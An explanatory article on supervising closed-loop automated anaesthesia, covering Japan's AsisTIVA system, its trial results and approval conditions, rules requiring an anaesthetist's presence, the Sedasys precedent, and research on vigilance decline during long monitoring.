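# Supervising automated anaesthesia: why a clinician stays in the room and what the watching demands

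## What an automated anaesthesia system does and what it leaves to the clinician

In automated anaesthesia, a machine sets the doses of anaesthetic drugs during an operation. It repeatedly measures the drugs' effect on the patient, compares it with a target and adjusts the dose, a process engineers call closed-loop control. An anaesthetist stays in the room, does everything the machine doesn't do, and takes over the dosing by hand if something goes wrong. Researchers have tried such systems on patients since the late 1980s. In 2022 Japan approved one that controls three drugs at once, which Nihon Kohden makes and sells as AsisTIVA.

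*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) gives the protocol used in the trial behind the approval, and a routine case in automatic mode roughly follows it. The anaesthetist attaches the usual monitors for heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, then a strip of electrodes across the forehead and another set on the forearm. Remifentanil, a short-acting opioid painkiller, starts at 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. About five minutes later propofol, the sedative, puts the patient to sleep. A dose of rocuronium relaxes the muscles, the anaesthetist passes a breathing tube into the windpipe, and automatic control begins. The surgeon operates for two and a half hours, the trial average. If all goes well, the anaesthetist doesn't have to adjust a pump in that time. The propofol then stops,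 a reversal drug restores muscle function, and about nine minutes later the patient opens their eyes.

Those three drugs match the three aims of a general anaesthetic. Propofol makes the patient unconscious. Remifentanil controls pain, which matters even in an unconscious patient because blood pressure and heart rate still jump when the surgeon cuts. Rocuronium keeps the patient still and the muscles slack enough for the surgeon to work. The *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022) from PMDA, the Japanese device regulator, divides the anaesthetic into three phases: induction, up to the loss of consciousness; maintenance, during the surgery; and awakening. Maintenance takes up most of the time and is the phase where automation has the most to do.

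### One turn of the loop

Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, compare a closed loop to cruise control, which reads a car's speed and adjusts the engine to hold the speed the driver chose. AsisTIVA is a bit more complicated because it works from two readings and runs three pumps.

The forehead electrodes supply the bispectral index (BIS), a number computed from the brain's electrical activity. It runs from 100 in someone fully awake to 0 when there is no detectable electrical activity, and AsisTIVA aims for 45. The forearm electrodes supply the train-of-four count, for which the monitor sends four electrical pulses to a nerve and counts the muscle twitches that follow. Four twitches mean little muscle relaxation, and zero means the deepest relaxation the count can register. AsisTIVA aims for one twitch.

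The software also needs to estimate how much drug has reached the brain, where it acts, because no sensor measures this. The drug enters a vein and takes a little time to reach the brain, so the levels in the blood and brain differ while the dose is changing. A mathematical model uses the doses given so far and the patient's details to predict the level in the brain, which anaesthetists call the effect-site concentration. This is an estimate for a typical patient with those details, and a particular patient may well differ.

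For propofol, the software starts recording the predicted concentration and the BIS together before the patient loses consciousness. Plotted on a graph, these pairs of numbers follow a backwards S. BIS stays high while there is little drug, drops steeply, then flattens out. The software fits a curve of that shape to the pairs and sets the target to the concentration at which the curve crosses 45. The pump speeds up or slows down to reach that target. Seconds later (PMDA's published text blacks out the exact interval), the software adds a new pair and slightly adjusts the curve and the target. Because the curve is fitted to each patient's own readings, the target can account for one patient needing twice as much propofol as another to reach 45.

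Remifentanil is harder, because no monitor in wide use measures pain in an unconscious person. The developers, at the University of Fukui, found an indirect route. Propofol and remifentanil strengthen each other, so the more remifentanil a patient has, the less propofol it takes to hold BIS at 45, though with diminishing returns. Call the remifentanil concentration *x* and the propofol concentration needed *y*. The software fits the curve

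y = c / (x − a) + b

where *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers that it works out afresh for each patient. However much remifentanil the patient gets, *y* never drops below *b*. The bend of the curve, where its slope is −1, lies √c above that floor. The software sets its target further along, where only 20% of that drop remains, and a little algebra puts this at x = a + 5√c. Beyond it, extra remifentanil would save hardly any propofol, and Nagata and colleagues take this as a sign that the pain relief has levelled off too. That seems a reasonable inference. But the reading underneath it is still BIS, so a bad BIS signal can mislead two pumps at once.

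The system uses its simplest method for rocuronium. The first dose abolishes all the twitches. When one comes back, the software runs the pump to hold the estimated concentration where it was at that moment.

Nagata and colleagues added safety rules to the equations for ordinary clinical use. If the BIS signal is poor, the system gradually raises the propofol target. If BIS suddenly climbs, the system raises propofol for a while, and at 70 or above it also raises the remifentanil target. When the calculated remifentanil value jumps, the pump gives an extra 50 to 100 micrograms at once. The propofol target can't go below 1.4 micrograms per millilitre, or 1.0 in patients aged 80 and over. All these rules favour giving more drug, because the developers wanted to prevent patients from waking during an operation, though doses stay within the limits on the drugs' labels. A supervising clinician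 should know about this bias. One patient in the trial spent long stretches with a BIS below 35, deeper than intended, because propofol was already at the minimum the software allowed.

The anaesthetist can also run part of the system by hand. Rocuronium has its own loop, so the anaesthetist can switch it in or out of automatic mode without disturbing the other drugs. Propofol can run automatically while the anaesthetist gives a painkiller other than remifentanil. The system cannot automate remifentanil while propofol is manual, because it derives the remifentanil target from the propofol calculation.

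### What the trial measured

Nagata and colleagues ran their trial at five Japanese hospitals between March and September 2020. They randomised 123 adults having planned surgery, and the safety analysis included 60 in each group. The efficacy analysis excluded one more patient from the automatic group because someone had set up the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in reverse order, and no sensor in the loop can identify the drug in a syringe.

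In the manual group, anaesthetists experienced in this kind of anaesthetic aimed for the same BIS range and twitch count as the machine. They chose a target propofol concentration, and the pump calculated the infusion rate. This is an open loop, because such pumps predict the concentration from a model and get no feedback from the patient (*Hybrid Intelligent System to Perform Fault Detection on BIS Sensor During Surgeries*, 2017). In the automatic group, an anaesthetist watched the patient continually. The trial therefore compared an anaesthetist plus a closed loop with an anaesthetist alone, and did not test how the machine would perform unsupervised.

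The main measure was the share of operating time, from first incision to last stitch, in which the patient met all three aims.

| Aim | What counted as meeting it | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | All the conditions below | 87.2% | 65.2% |
| Unconsciousness | BIS from 35 to 55 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain control | No sudden 20% rise in systolic blood pressure and heart rate | 99.6% | 99.9% |
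| Muscle relaxation | Train-of-four count of exactly 1 | 90.8% | 72.3% |

Most of the 22-point gap comes from muscle relaxation. If we count only the time when unconsciousness and pain control were both adequate, the figures are 96.1% and 89.9%, a gap of about six points. The rule for relaxation was so strict that a patient lying perfectly still while a surgeon repairs a broken forearm would fail it with a count of 2. A pump making small corrections all day will keep the count at exactly 1 better than a busy person can, but it's not obvious that the patient gains much. Nagata and colleagues rank relaxation below the other two aims and suggest automating it only in operations that really need it. The machine also had bad cases, including one patient whose relaxation was on target only 29% of the time. The investigators blame the worst results on electrical noise from the surgeon's instruments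 and on the surgeon's movements.

The measure of pain control can only detect too little painkiller. A patient given far too much remifentanil, with a slow pulse and low blood pressure, would still score perfectly. This matters because the algorithm gives more remifentanil than anaesthetists do, as Nagata and colleagues acknowledge. For unconsciousness, BIS both controls the pumps and determines the score. If BIS misrepresents a patient's state, the loop will hold the wrong depth of anaesthesia and still score perfectly.

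The trial was a non-inferiority study, designed to show that the machine is not meaningfully worse than the anaesthetists. Nagata and colleagues say they chose this design because they didn't want to make anaesthetists anxious about their jobs, and add that the results can be read as showing superiority. PMDA concluded only that the system managed anaesthesia at a level similar to conventional care. It also asked about induction, which the main measure left out. In an extra analysis, sedation was on target for 85% of the time before incision in the automatic group and 68% in the manual group. Patients took about a minute longer to wake after automatic control (9.4 minutes against 8.4), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

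The trial gave some reassurance about safety. Investigators found no device malfunctions and no serious adverse events that they could link to the device. Adverse events of any kind occurred in 54 of 60 patients in the automatic group and all 60 in the manual group, but the most common was pain from the procedure. A trial of this size can't detect rare disasters. NICE, which assesses medical technologies for the health service in England, cites a survey that put accidental awareness under general anaesthesia at about 1 case in 15,000. Even if the machine had made awareness twenty times more likely, there would most probably have been no case among the 60 patients in the automatic group.

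### The evidence since, and where the system is in use

The best recent summary is a meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues, published in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in April 2026. It covers closed-loop control of the drugs that cause unconsciousness, but not the other two aims. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis pooled 17 trials with 1,898 patients and found that automation increased the time spent within 10 BIS units of the target by 17.6%. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* puts this at about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour operation. It also reports that time in deep anaesthesia, with a BIS below 40, fell by 17.2%, and that the breathing tube came out 1.7 minutes sooner. Time in light anaesthesia, with a BIS above 60, did not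 differ.

AsisTIVA's lead on BIS was smaller, at about eight percentage points. It kept BIS between 35 and 55 for 96.2% of the time, against 88.1% for the Japanese anaesthetists. That range is the same as 45 plus or minus 10. The anaesthetists were already good at this, which left less room for improvement.

Avoiding excessively deep anaesthesia probably benefits patients. Eichhorn notes that excessive depth can contribute to unstable circulation during surgery and to confusion afterwards. But the meta-analysis found no difference in how often patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, one measure that should have shown a benefit. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems*, a review of 20 studies, did find that blood pressure stayed in range slightly more often under closed-loop control (88% of the time) than under manual control (85%).

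Eichhorn reports no certainty rating for the pooled figures, so it is unclear how far to trust them. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, searched for randomised trials of closed-loop intravenous drug delivery in adults up to November 2022. They started from the view that only limited evidence favoured closed loops over manual dosing, and only in certain settings. They called the technology a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit. On the fairest reading, closed loops hold BIS nearer its target than people do, but the evidence that patients end up healthier is much weaker.

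AsisTIVA is in limited use. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *新医療機器として承認された医療機器について* (2022), a notice of newly approved devices, dates its approval to 29 September 2022. Sales began in 2023, after the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists had published guidelines for its use. *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA* (Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that three university hospitals, Fukui, Tohoku and Tokushima, were certified to use it by February 2025. Tokushima University Hospital's *全静脈麻酔支援シリンジポンプ制御ソフトウェア（AsisTIVA）を用いた全身麻酔時の麻酔薬の体内濃度の検討* (2025), a notice about a study of drug concentrations, counts 215 patients there between May 2024 and July 2025, or about 14 a month. Hiroshima University Hospital's *AsisTIVA の有効性に関する疫学臨床研究* describes a study of the system's effectiveness that will include patients up to March 2029. By comparison, Japan has about 2.85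 million general anaesthetics a year and some 13,000 anaesthetists, according to *循環制御用ロボット麻酔システムの開発* (2025), a report from AMED, the country's medical research agency.

The software is still changing. In February 2026 the developers' own hospital approved a study aimed at improving the painkiller algorithm (University of Fukui Hospital, *全静脈麻酔支援シリンジポンプ制御ソフトウェアにおける鎮痛薬投与アルゴリズム改良の探索的観察研究*, 2026). Anyone supervising a later version should check whether the remifentanil equation above still applies.

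### Simpler loops and learned models

Automation is more modest for the many anaesthetics that rely on an inhaled gas to keep the patient unconscious. In the manual method described by NICE, the anaesthetist monitors the concentrations of oxygen and anaesthetic in the patient's exhaled breath (the "end-tidal" concentrations) and adjusts the vaporiser and the flow of fresh gas accordingly. With end-tidal control, the anaesthetist chooses a concentration and the machine makes the adjustments needed to hold it, which keeps the level steadier and wastes less gas.

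End-tidal control automates a drug level. The anaesthetist still judges whether that level is enough for this patient at this point in the operation, and still decides on the painkiller and the muscle relaxant. AsisTIVA goes further by measuring an effect of the drug and working out the dose from it. A clinician who moves from end-tidal control to a system like this hands over one more judgement, but also has to check whether the measured effect is genuine.

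In AsisTIVA's published algorithm, people chose the equations, and the software only fits a few numbers to each patient. Tokushima University (2025) announced that "AI" adjusts the doses, and press coverage tends to use the term for all of these systems, but the algorithm is not AI in the usual current sense of a model that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data. The older CLADS system also follows a fixed rule. According to *Robotic Anesthesia* (2011), it changes the propofol rate based on the distance of BIS from 50, the time since the infusion began, and the known delays before a change in rate takes effect. CONCERT-CL, a Chinese system, adds BIS feedback to a standard model of how the body handles propofol. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) tested it on 180 patients in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*.

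Learned models exist mostly as prototypes. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* describes an experiment by Moore and colleagues in which reinforcement learning, a method that improves by trial and error, controlled propofol in healthy volunteers with good accuracy. A clinician supervising a controller that uses fixed equations can learn in advance that a poor BIS signal will make it give more propofol, and can watch for this. A learned controller might perform better on average but still be harder to predict in a given case.

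### What stays with the clinician

The anaesthetist still does much of the work. The software does not manage the airway, so the anaesthetist places the breathing tube, checks its position and keeps the patient ventilated. The anaesthetist also manages bleeding. AsisTIVA displays blood pressure but does not use it to calculate doses. If a patient bleeds and the pressure falls while BIS stays near 45, the pumps can go on delivering much the same propofol as before. The anaesthetist has to notice, give fluid or blood, and decide whether the patient can tolerate that dose. The developers want to automate some of this. University of Fukui's *研究室 リレー紹介*, an introduction to the department, mentions a system under development that gives fluid and a pressure-raising drug when blood pressure drops.

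An anaesthetist who hears from the surgeon that the next step will be painful can deepen the anaesthetic beforehand. The software can respond only once the step affects the readings. Nagata and colleagues list this as a limitation, which they partly remedy with the quick extra doses of remifentanil. They also say the system can't accommodate an anaesthetist's preference for a particular patient, such as more painkiller and less sedative.

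The clinician's hardest job to describe is judging whether the readings make sense. Seger and Cannesson imagine a ventilator that adjusts a patient's breathing to keep exhaled carbon dioxide at a set level. This is easy to program for ordinary conditions. But if a clot blocks blood flow to the lungs, exhaled carbon dioxide falls, and the ventilator would respond by reducing the breathing. It would be working as designed, but the patient would need a very different response. The same problem can arise with BIS and the twitch count, because some diseases and drugs change the readings without changing what they are supposed to represent. Sensors and pumps can also fail, and these failures have their own procedures for taking over by hand.

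Automating one part of an anaesthetic also doesn't keep the other parts under control. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (2025), a trial in burn surgery, a rule-based system set the painkiller dose using a monitor of the body's response to injury. BIS was on target 37% of the time, compared with 43% under standard practice, and patients in both groups were too deeply anaesthetised about half the time.

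It's not clear how much work the machine saves. Kawanishi and colleagues say it lets the anaesthetist concentrate on other parts of the job, which is plausible. Nihon Kohden argued to the regulator, PMDA, that automation could reduce errors due to fatigue in long operations. PMDA accepted that fewer manual steps might mean fewer slips, but pointed out that the trial hadn't shown this. It also doubted that the system would shorten working hours, since an anaesthetist still has to supervise it.

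### Watching a machine that acts

Human oversight of medical software takes different forms. When a program reads scans and suggests a diagnosis, oversight usually means that a doctor checks the suggestion against the scan, and nothing happens to the patient until the doctor agrees. (Whether doctors catch the program's mistakes this way is open to doubt.) Seger and Cannesson describe a similar limit on decision-support software in the operating theatre. It can notify the anaesthetist or suggest good practice but can't intervene, so the loop stays open until a person acts.

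A closed loop has no such pause. By the time the anaesthetist sees a new propofol rate on the screen, the pump is already delivering the drug at that rate. No one could approve each change in advance, because the software recalculates every few seconds for hours, and a system that required approval each time would save no work. The safeguard is a person who notices when the doses no longer suit the patient and stops the machine in time.

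The two jobs therefore feel very different. A reviewer has an answer to examine and can, within reason, take a few more minutes over a difficult one. A supervising clinician is prompted only by alarms, which cover only the problems that someone anticipated. Most of the time the clinician should do nothing, but when action is needed they may have to notice without an alarm, perhaps two hours into an uneventful case, while the pumps keep running.

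## Who must be present, and the reasons given

Anaesthetists had to stay with their patients long before any machine could run a routine anaesthetic. The *American Society of Anesthesiologists Standards for Basic Intra-Operative Monitoring*, adopted in October 1986, requires "qualified anesthesia personnel" to be in the room throughout every general anaesthetic, every regional anaesthetic (which numbs part of the body), and sedation under an anaesthetist's care. The only reason the society gives is that a patient's condition changes rapidly during anaesthesia.

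Harvard Medical School set minimum monitoring standards for its nine teaching hospitals in the same year. According to *Monitoring and transfer*, published by Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists (RCoA), Harvard wanted to make patients safer and hold down the rising cost of lawsuits. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) calls ASA's version the first detailed, minute-to-minute requirements for daily procedural practice in modern health care.

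### What the professional societies require

ASA reaffirmed its presence rule in December 2020, and the rule's wording in *Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring* is the same as in 1986. ASA may have amended the document since then. A hospital policy, *Intra-Anesthesia Care* (2025), cites an October 2025 amendment and repeats the presence rule unchanged. ASA kept this rule even as it required more monitoring equipment. In 1986 it only encouraged measuring blood oxygen with a pulse oximeter and carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, and it now requires both.

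ASA allows two exceptions to the presence requirement. Where staff face a direct hazard such as radiation, they may step out and observe intermittently from a distance, provided they arrange some way of monitoring the patient. If an emergency calls the anaesthetist away, they must weigh it against their own patient's condition and choose who stays with that patient. In extenuating circumstances, the anaesthetist may also waive many of the equipment requirements, but not the presence requirement, and ASA recommends noting the waiver in the patient's record.

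ASA requires staff to be present continuously, which it defines as without any interruption, but to evaluate the patient's breathing and circulation continually, which it defines as repeated regularly and frequently. It therefore does not require unbroken attention.

In Britain, the Association of Anaesthetists calls the continuous presence of a trained anaesthetist the cornerstone of patient safety in its *Recommendations for standards of monitoring during anaesthesia and recovery 2021* (Klein, Meek and colleagues, 2021). It says the anaesthetist should stay until the team has finished its end-of-operation checks and trained staff have taken over the patient's care. The Association is now updating this guidance, according to its list of *Guidelines under review*.

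The British guidance also allows an anaesthetist to hand the monitoring to a trained health worker when a patient is having surgery under a nerve block, awake and without sedation. The anaesthetist must be immediately available for the first 15 minutes after the block, and after that must be able to return within two minutes. If the patient later needs sedation, the anaesthetist must return and stay until the patient is awake and talking again.

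For other patients, a hospital may delegate the watch to an anaesthesia associate, a trained professional who isn't a doctor and works under a consultant's supervision. An anaesthetist may also leave briefly to help save a life nearby. If no colleague can take over, a dedicated assistant has to stay and watch the patient.

Klein and colleagues recommend using both a brain-activity monitor and a twitch monitor whenever a patient is given an intravenous anaesthetic with a muscle relaxant. AsisTIVA uses the same two kinds of signal, so a British anaesthetist should be watching them with or without automation.

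The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists asks for more than the ASA does. Its monitoring guideline, *安全な麻酔のためのモニター指針* (2014), calls for the doctor in charge of the anaesthetic to be present and to watch without interruption. It is doubtful that anyone can do that for hours.

The society also explains, in *臨床工学技士の術中麻酔関連補助業務に関する FAQ*, what clinical engineers may do during anaesthesia. These engineers look after ventilators and other life-support equipment in Japanese hospitals. An engineer may adjust equipment on a doctor's specific instructions, with an anaesthetist in the same room, but may not inject anaesthetic drugs directly or operate the vaporiser, because the society regards those doses as a matter of medical judgement. The society also says that, in principle, the anaesthetist may not leave the operating room even with an engineer's help, because someone has to keep assessing the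 patient. If a trained engineer's help does not allow the anaesthetist to leave, pump software probably should not either.

### What device regulators add

Regulators can attach conditions to a machine's approval. PMDA recommended approving AsisTIVA on condition that Nihon Kohden take steps to ensure that users have enough knowledge and experience, and that they learn how the system works and how to respond in an emergency. Users must also follow a proper-use guideline written by the relevant academic societies. PMDA wanted it to cover troubleshooting and user training. The guideline has more force than ordinary professional advice because the approval depends on it.

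The English translation of the approval condition refers to "anesthesiologists", but the Japanese text, *審議結果報告書* (2022), takes precedence and uses the ordinary word for doctors. The condition alone therefore doesn't seem to restrict the system to certified specialists, so who may use it depends on the societies' guideline.

The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists requires a qualified anaesthetist to be stationed in the operating room even for a monitor that predicts low blood pressure but gives no drugs. *術中低血圧予測モニター使用指針* (2023), which the society wrote with the country's society of cardiovascular anaesthetists, also restricts the monitor to accredited hospitals.

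PMDA also decided which patients AsisTIVA may treat. Nihon Kohden had asked for approval in all adults who could receive the three drugs, including groups left out of its trial. PMDA accepted two of those groups and refused four. The ASA class in the table is a standard rating of general health from 1 (healthy) to 6. Class 4 means severe disease that constantly threatens life.

| Patients left out of the trial | Decision | PMDA's reason |
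|---|---|---|
| ASA class 4 or above | Excluded | Their condition is unstable and they often need unusual dosing |
| Patients cooled during surgery, to about 34°C | Excluded | The body may break down drugs more slowly |
| Patients having cardiovascular surgery | Excluded | Their circulation is likely to be unstable |
| Pregnant women | Excluded | They are more sensitive to anaesthetics, and dosing follows different rules |
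| Patients with a nerve block | Allowed, with a warning | Management of the general anaesthetic is not separate in practice |
| Breastfeeding women | Allowed, with a warning | Management during surgery is much the same |

Class 3 patients are within the approved range, but only two of them had automatic control in the trial. PMDA also made Nihon Kohden warn users that it has no evidence on using automatic control with drugs that weren't in the trial. A clinician needs to know these limits before the operation, because supervision starts with deciding whether the patient should be on the machine.

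Nihon Kohden first proposed the name "Robotic Anesthesia Software". PMDA worried that people might think a robot was replacing the anaesthetist. It also pointed out that "robot" usually means something with its own sensors and moving parts, whereas this product is software on an ordinary computer. It suggested "Syringe Pump Control Software for Robotic Anesthesia". The subcommittee that made the final decision dropped the word "robotic" and chose "Syringe Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia".

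Japan and the United States both publish broader advice on closed-loop devices. The Japanese health ministry's *次世代医療機器評価指標の公表について* (2021) lists points for manufacturers and reviewers to consider, and explains that they are not a legal standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, in 2023. FDA asks manufacturers to plan for sensors that fail or give wrong readings, to provide a fallback mode for when automatic control can't continue, and to consider that users may lose track of what the machine is doing or come to trust it too much. The guidance doesn't specify who has to be in the room, but FDA can do so when it approves a particular device.

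Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot abnormal behaviour, override the output and stop the system. They must also stay alert to their own tendency to trust the system too much. A separate article requires whoever deploys the system, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

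The EU AI Act treats automated anaesthesia as high-risk if the software counts as AI. EU device law puts closed-loop treatment systems in its strictest class, which requires an outside body to assess them, and an AI system that needs such an assessment is high-risk under the Act. The Act is not aimed at programs that only carry out rules written by people, so AsisTIVA, with its fixed equations, is a borderline case. The Act would much more clearly cover a learned controller.

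The duty does not apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date appears to be 2 August 2028. Article 14 is also less demanding than ASA's rule in one respect, because it doesn't specify where the overseer must be. Someone watching a screen in another room might satisfy it, if they could understand the system and stop it in time.

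### Do the reasons hold up?

The ASA's stated reason is that a patient's condition can change quickly under anaesthesia. The other rules and approvals suggest three more reasons: the machine measures too little, it hasn't been tested on enough patients, and someone has to be responsible for the patient. Better technology would weaken some of these reasons but not others, though people tend to treat them as one.

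The need to respond quickly is a good reason to have a clinician present during general anaesthesia. A patient who has had propofol and a muscle relaxant can't breathe unaided, so a disconnected breathing tube is an immediate emergency, and perfect automated dosing wouldn't prevent it. The British exception for nerve blocks applies to patients who are breathing for themselves and can say when something feels wrong, and even then help has to be no more than two minutes away. But a quick response requires a skilled person very close by, who need not be in the room the whole time. ASA already accepts intermittent observation from outside the room when there is radiation inside it.

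The argument about measurement is also strong, at least for now. ASA requires staff to keep evaluating oxygenation, ventilation, circulation and temperature. AsisTIVA doesn't use any of the four to set its doses, so staff must still do nearly all of this monitoring themselves. The argument would weaken if developers added more sensors, but those wouldn't enable the machine to put a displaced breathing tube back.

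The Japanese investigators found no malfunctions in 60 cases, but by the usual 95% standard, a trial that small can't rule out a malfunction in almost one anaesthetic in twenty. If the system malfunctions in a proportion *p* of anaesthetics and cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without a malfunction is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* were 4.9%, the chance of 60 cases in a row without a malfunction would still be about 5%.

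There is a handy shortcut: after *n* cases with no failures, the highest rate still compatible with the evidence is about 3/n.

| Cases with no malfunction | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9%, about 1 in 20 |
| 150 | 2.0%, about 1 in 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, about 1 in 10,000 |

A malfunction rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 285 malfunctions a year across Japan's 2.85 million annual general anaesthetics. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 30,000 anaesthetics without a failure. Three hospitals, each working at Tokushima's pace of about 14 cases a month, would need nearly 60 years to reach that number.

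PMDA acknowledged that the evidence was limited. Most of the operations were fairly short (half of those in the automatic group took 135 minutes or less), and they covered a narrow range of surgery. PMDA therefore required a follow-up survey, which Nihon Kohden had not planned. The survey will include 150 patients, half of them in ASA class 3, at two hospitals.

The survey's size is based on the trial, where 3 of the 60 patients in the automatic group had an adverse event that investigators couldn't rule out as related to the device. At that 5% rate, 59 patients give a 95% chance of at least one such event, and allowing for dropouts raises the number to 75 in each half of the survey. Those events were headache, fever and insomnia. A survey of this size will probably detect more events like these, but it would have only about a 14% chance of detecting a dangerous fault that occurred once in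 1,000 anaesthetics.

All this justifies a supervising clinician only if the clinician catches the failures. Suppose the machine fails dangerously once in 1,000 cases. If the clinician catches nine in ten of these failures in time to prevent harm, one patient in 10,000 is harmed. If the clinician catches only half, one in 2,000 is. A small trial with no malfunctions cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because the anaesthetists had no malfunction to catch.

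The last reason is accountability. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists makes the anaesthetist responsible for dividing up the work, giving clear instructions and preventing other staff from taking on too much. Software can't take on that responsibility. But accountability does little to justify presence in the room, because a consultant already answers for patients whom a trainee or an anaesthesia associate is watching. It does require that the responsible person can find out what is happening and change it. Otherwise, a hospital could end up paying someone to sit beside the machine mainly to take the blame.

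Anaesthetists wrote the societies' rules, and the rules protect their jobs. That doesn't make their reasons wrong, but it is a good reason to look closely at what happened when a company tried to do without anaesthetists.

### Sedasys: propofol without an anaesthetist in the room

Sedasys, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, gave propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a camera examination of the upper gut. A gastroenterologist's team ran it, with no anaesthetist in the room. The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure. It also tested responsiveness by prompting the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a vibrating handset. The team chose the infusion rate, and the machine's main role was to reduce or stop the propofol if the patient stopped responding, oxygen levels fell or breathing faltered.

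FDA's outside advisers supported the device in 2009, but FDA refused to approve it the following year. The company appealed, and in May 2013 FDA approved Sedasys only for adults in ASA class 1 or 2 having one of those two examinations. The device could provide only minimal to moderate sedation, in which a patient still responds to speech or touch. FDA also required staff to be trained in propofol's effects on breathing and circulation, and an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available to help.

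ASA had argued against the device. Arthur Atchabahian and Thomas Hemmerling, two anaesthetists who favour automation, summarised the objections in a 2014 editorial that is also called *Robotic Anesthesia*. Sedasys couldn't anticipate the uncomfortable parts of an examination, or allow for the speed and skill of a particular doctor. Propofol has no antidote, and if a patient became too deeply sedated, the machine couldn't lift the jaw to open the airway or ventilate the patient with a face mask. (They also describe Sedasys as following the brain's electrical activity, which the approved device did not do.)

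The two editorialists argued that if regulators would let gastroenterologists use a machine like Sedasys, it made little sense to withhold closed-loop systems tested on thousands of patients from anaesthetists, who are experts in giving these drugs. Their complaint about inconsistency is reasonable, though Sedasys was meant to produce much lighter sedation than a general anaesthetic.

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016, after poor sales. People who followed the case offer several explanations. One is that anaesthetists opposed it and had influence in the hospitals that might have bought it. Another is that Sedasys gave light sedation, while many American doctors and patients were used to the deeper sedation an anaesthetist could give. Money may also have mattered, because American insurers often paid the anaesthetist separately, so a clinic that bought the machine took on a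 new cost while someone else saved money. The clinic also still needed an anaesthesia professional close at hand. In addition, the company was cutting back its medical device business at the time.

These pressures acted together, so nobody can say with confidence which was decisive. The limits on use and the way insurers paid seem to explain more than professional hostility alone, because clinics were free to buy the machine after 2013 and mostly didn't, though the hostility may have helped produce those limits. The company did not withdraw Sedasys because of a safety finding, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the machine was dangerous. For the reasons in the table above, a few years of light use on healthy patients are also too little to establish that it was safe.

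Sedasys is also weak evidence about general anaesthesia, because its patients breathed for themselves and could squeeze a handset when asked. They were much like the awake patients whom a British anaesthetist may leave with a trained health worker. Leaving a paralysed patient on a ventilator without an anaesthetist in the room would be far harder to justify.

### What the rule costs

Nihon Kohden presented AsisTIVA as a response to a shortage of anaesthetists. The company told PMDA that Japan had about 11,700 anaesthetists for about 2.38 million general anaesthetics a year. Many anaesthetists work in cities, so hospitals elsewhere struggle to find enough, and many work long hours. If the company's figures are comparable with AMED's newer ones, the annual load has grown from about 203 anaesthetics per anaesthetist to about 219.

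In the Japanese trial, operations in the automatic group took a little over three hours on average, from the start of the anaesthetic to the last stitch. If that is typical, keeping one anaesthetist with every patient takes more than eight million hours a year across Japan. AsisTIVA is unlikely to reduce those hours, as PMDA pointed out, but it might make the work easier by taking over some of the monitoring and pump adjustments.

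Proper supervision may take more than one person per patient. Klein and colleagues want departments to have a spare anaesthetist on duty to relieve those working alone on long cases, because tired people become less vigilant. The cost of supervision would then include the spare anaesthetist.

A small hospital with no experienced anaesthetist can't use AsisTIVA to fill the gap, because the approval requires a doctor who already has the relevant knowledge and experience. Large city hospitals can meet the conditions, but they have less of a shortage to solve. Atchabahian and Hemmerling expected automation eventually to reduce the number of physicians needed per patient, with less highly trained staff doing more of the work. ASA's rule allows some of this, since "qualified anesthesia personnel" includes people who are not physicians, but a hospital would still need one of them in every room.

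## Why attention fades during long watching

Hospitals can require an anaesthetist to stay beside a patient for three hours, but very few people can watch anything closely for that long. Someone looking out for a rare signal becomes less likely to notice it as the watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They began to study it during the Second World War, after British airmen hunting German submarines missed more blips on their radar screens the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard.

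The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the test Mackworth devised. A pointer moved round a plain white dial, one step a second, and occasionally skipped a step. Volunteers had to report each skip. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements. Some volunteers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

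Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to the National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Volunteers who took the break recovered fully. In another version of the test, volunteers also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their performance then rose sharply. Mackworth told another group to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone", but this warning made no difference.

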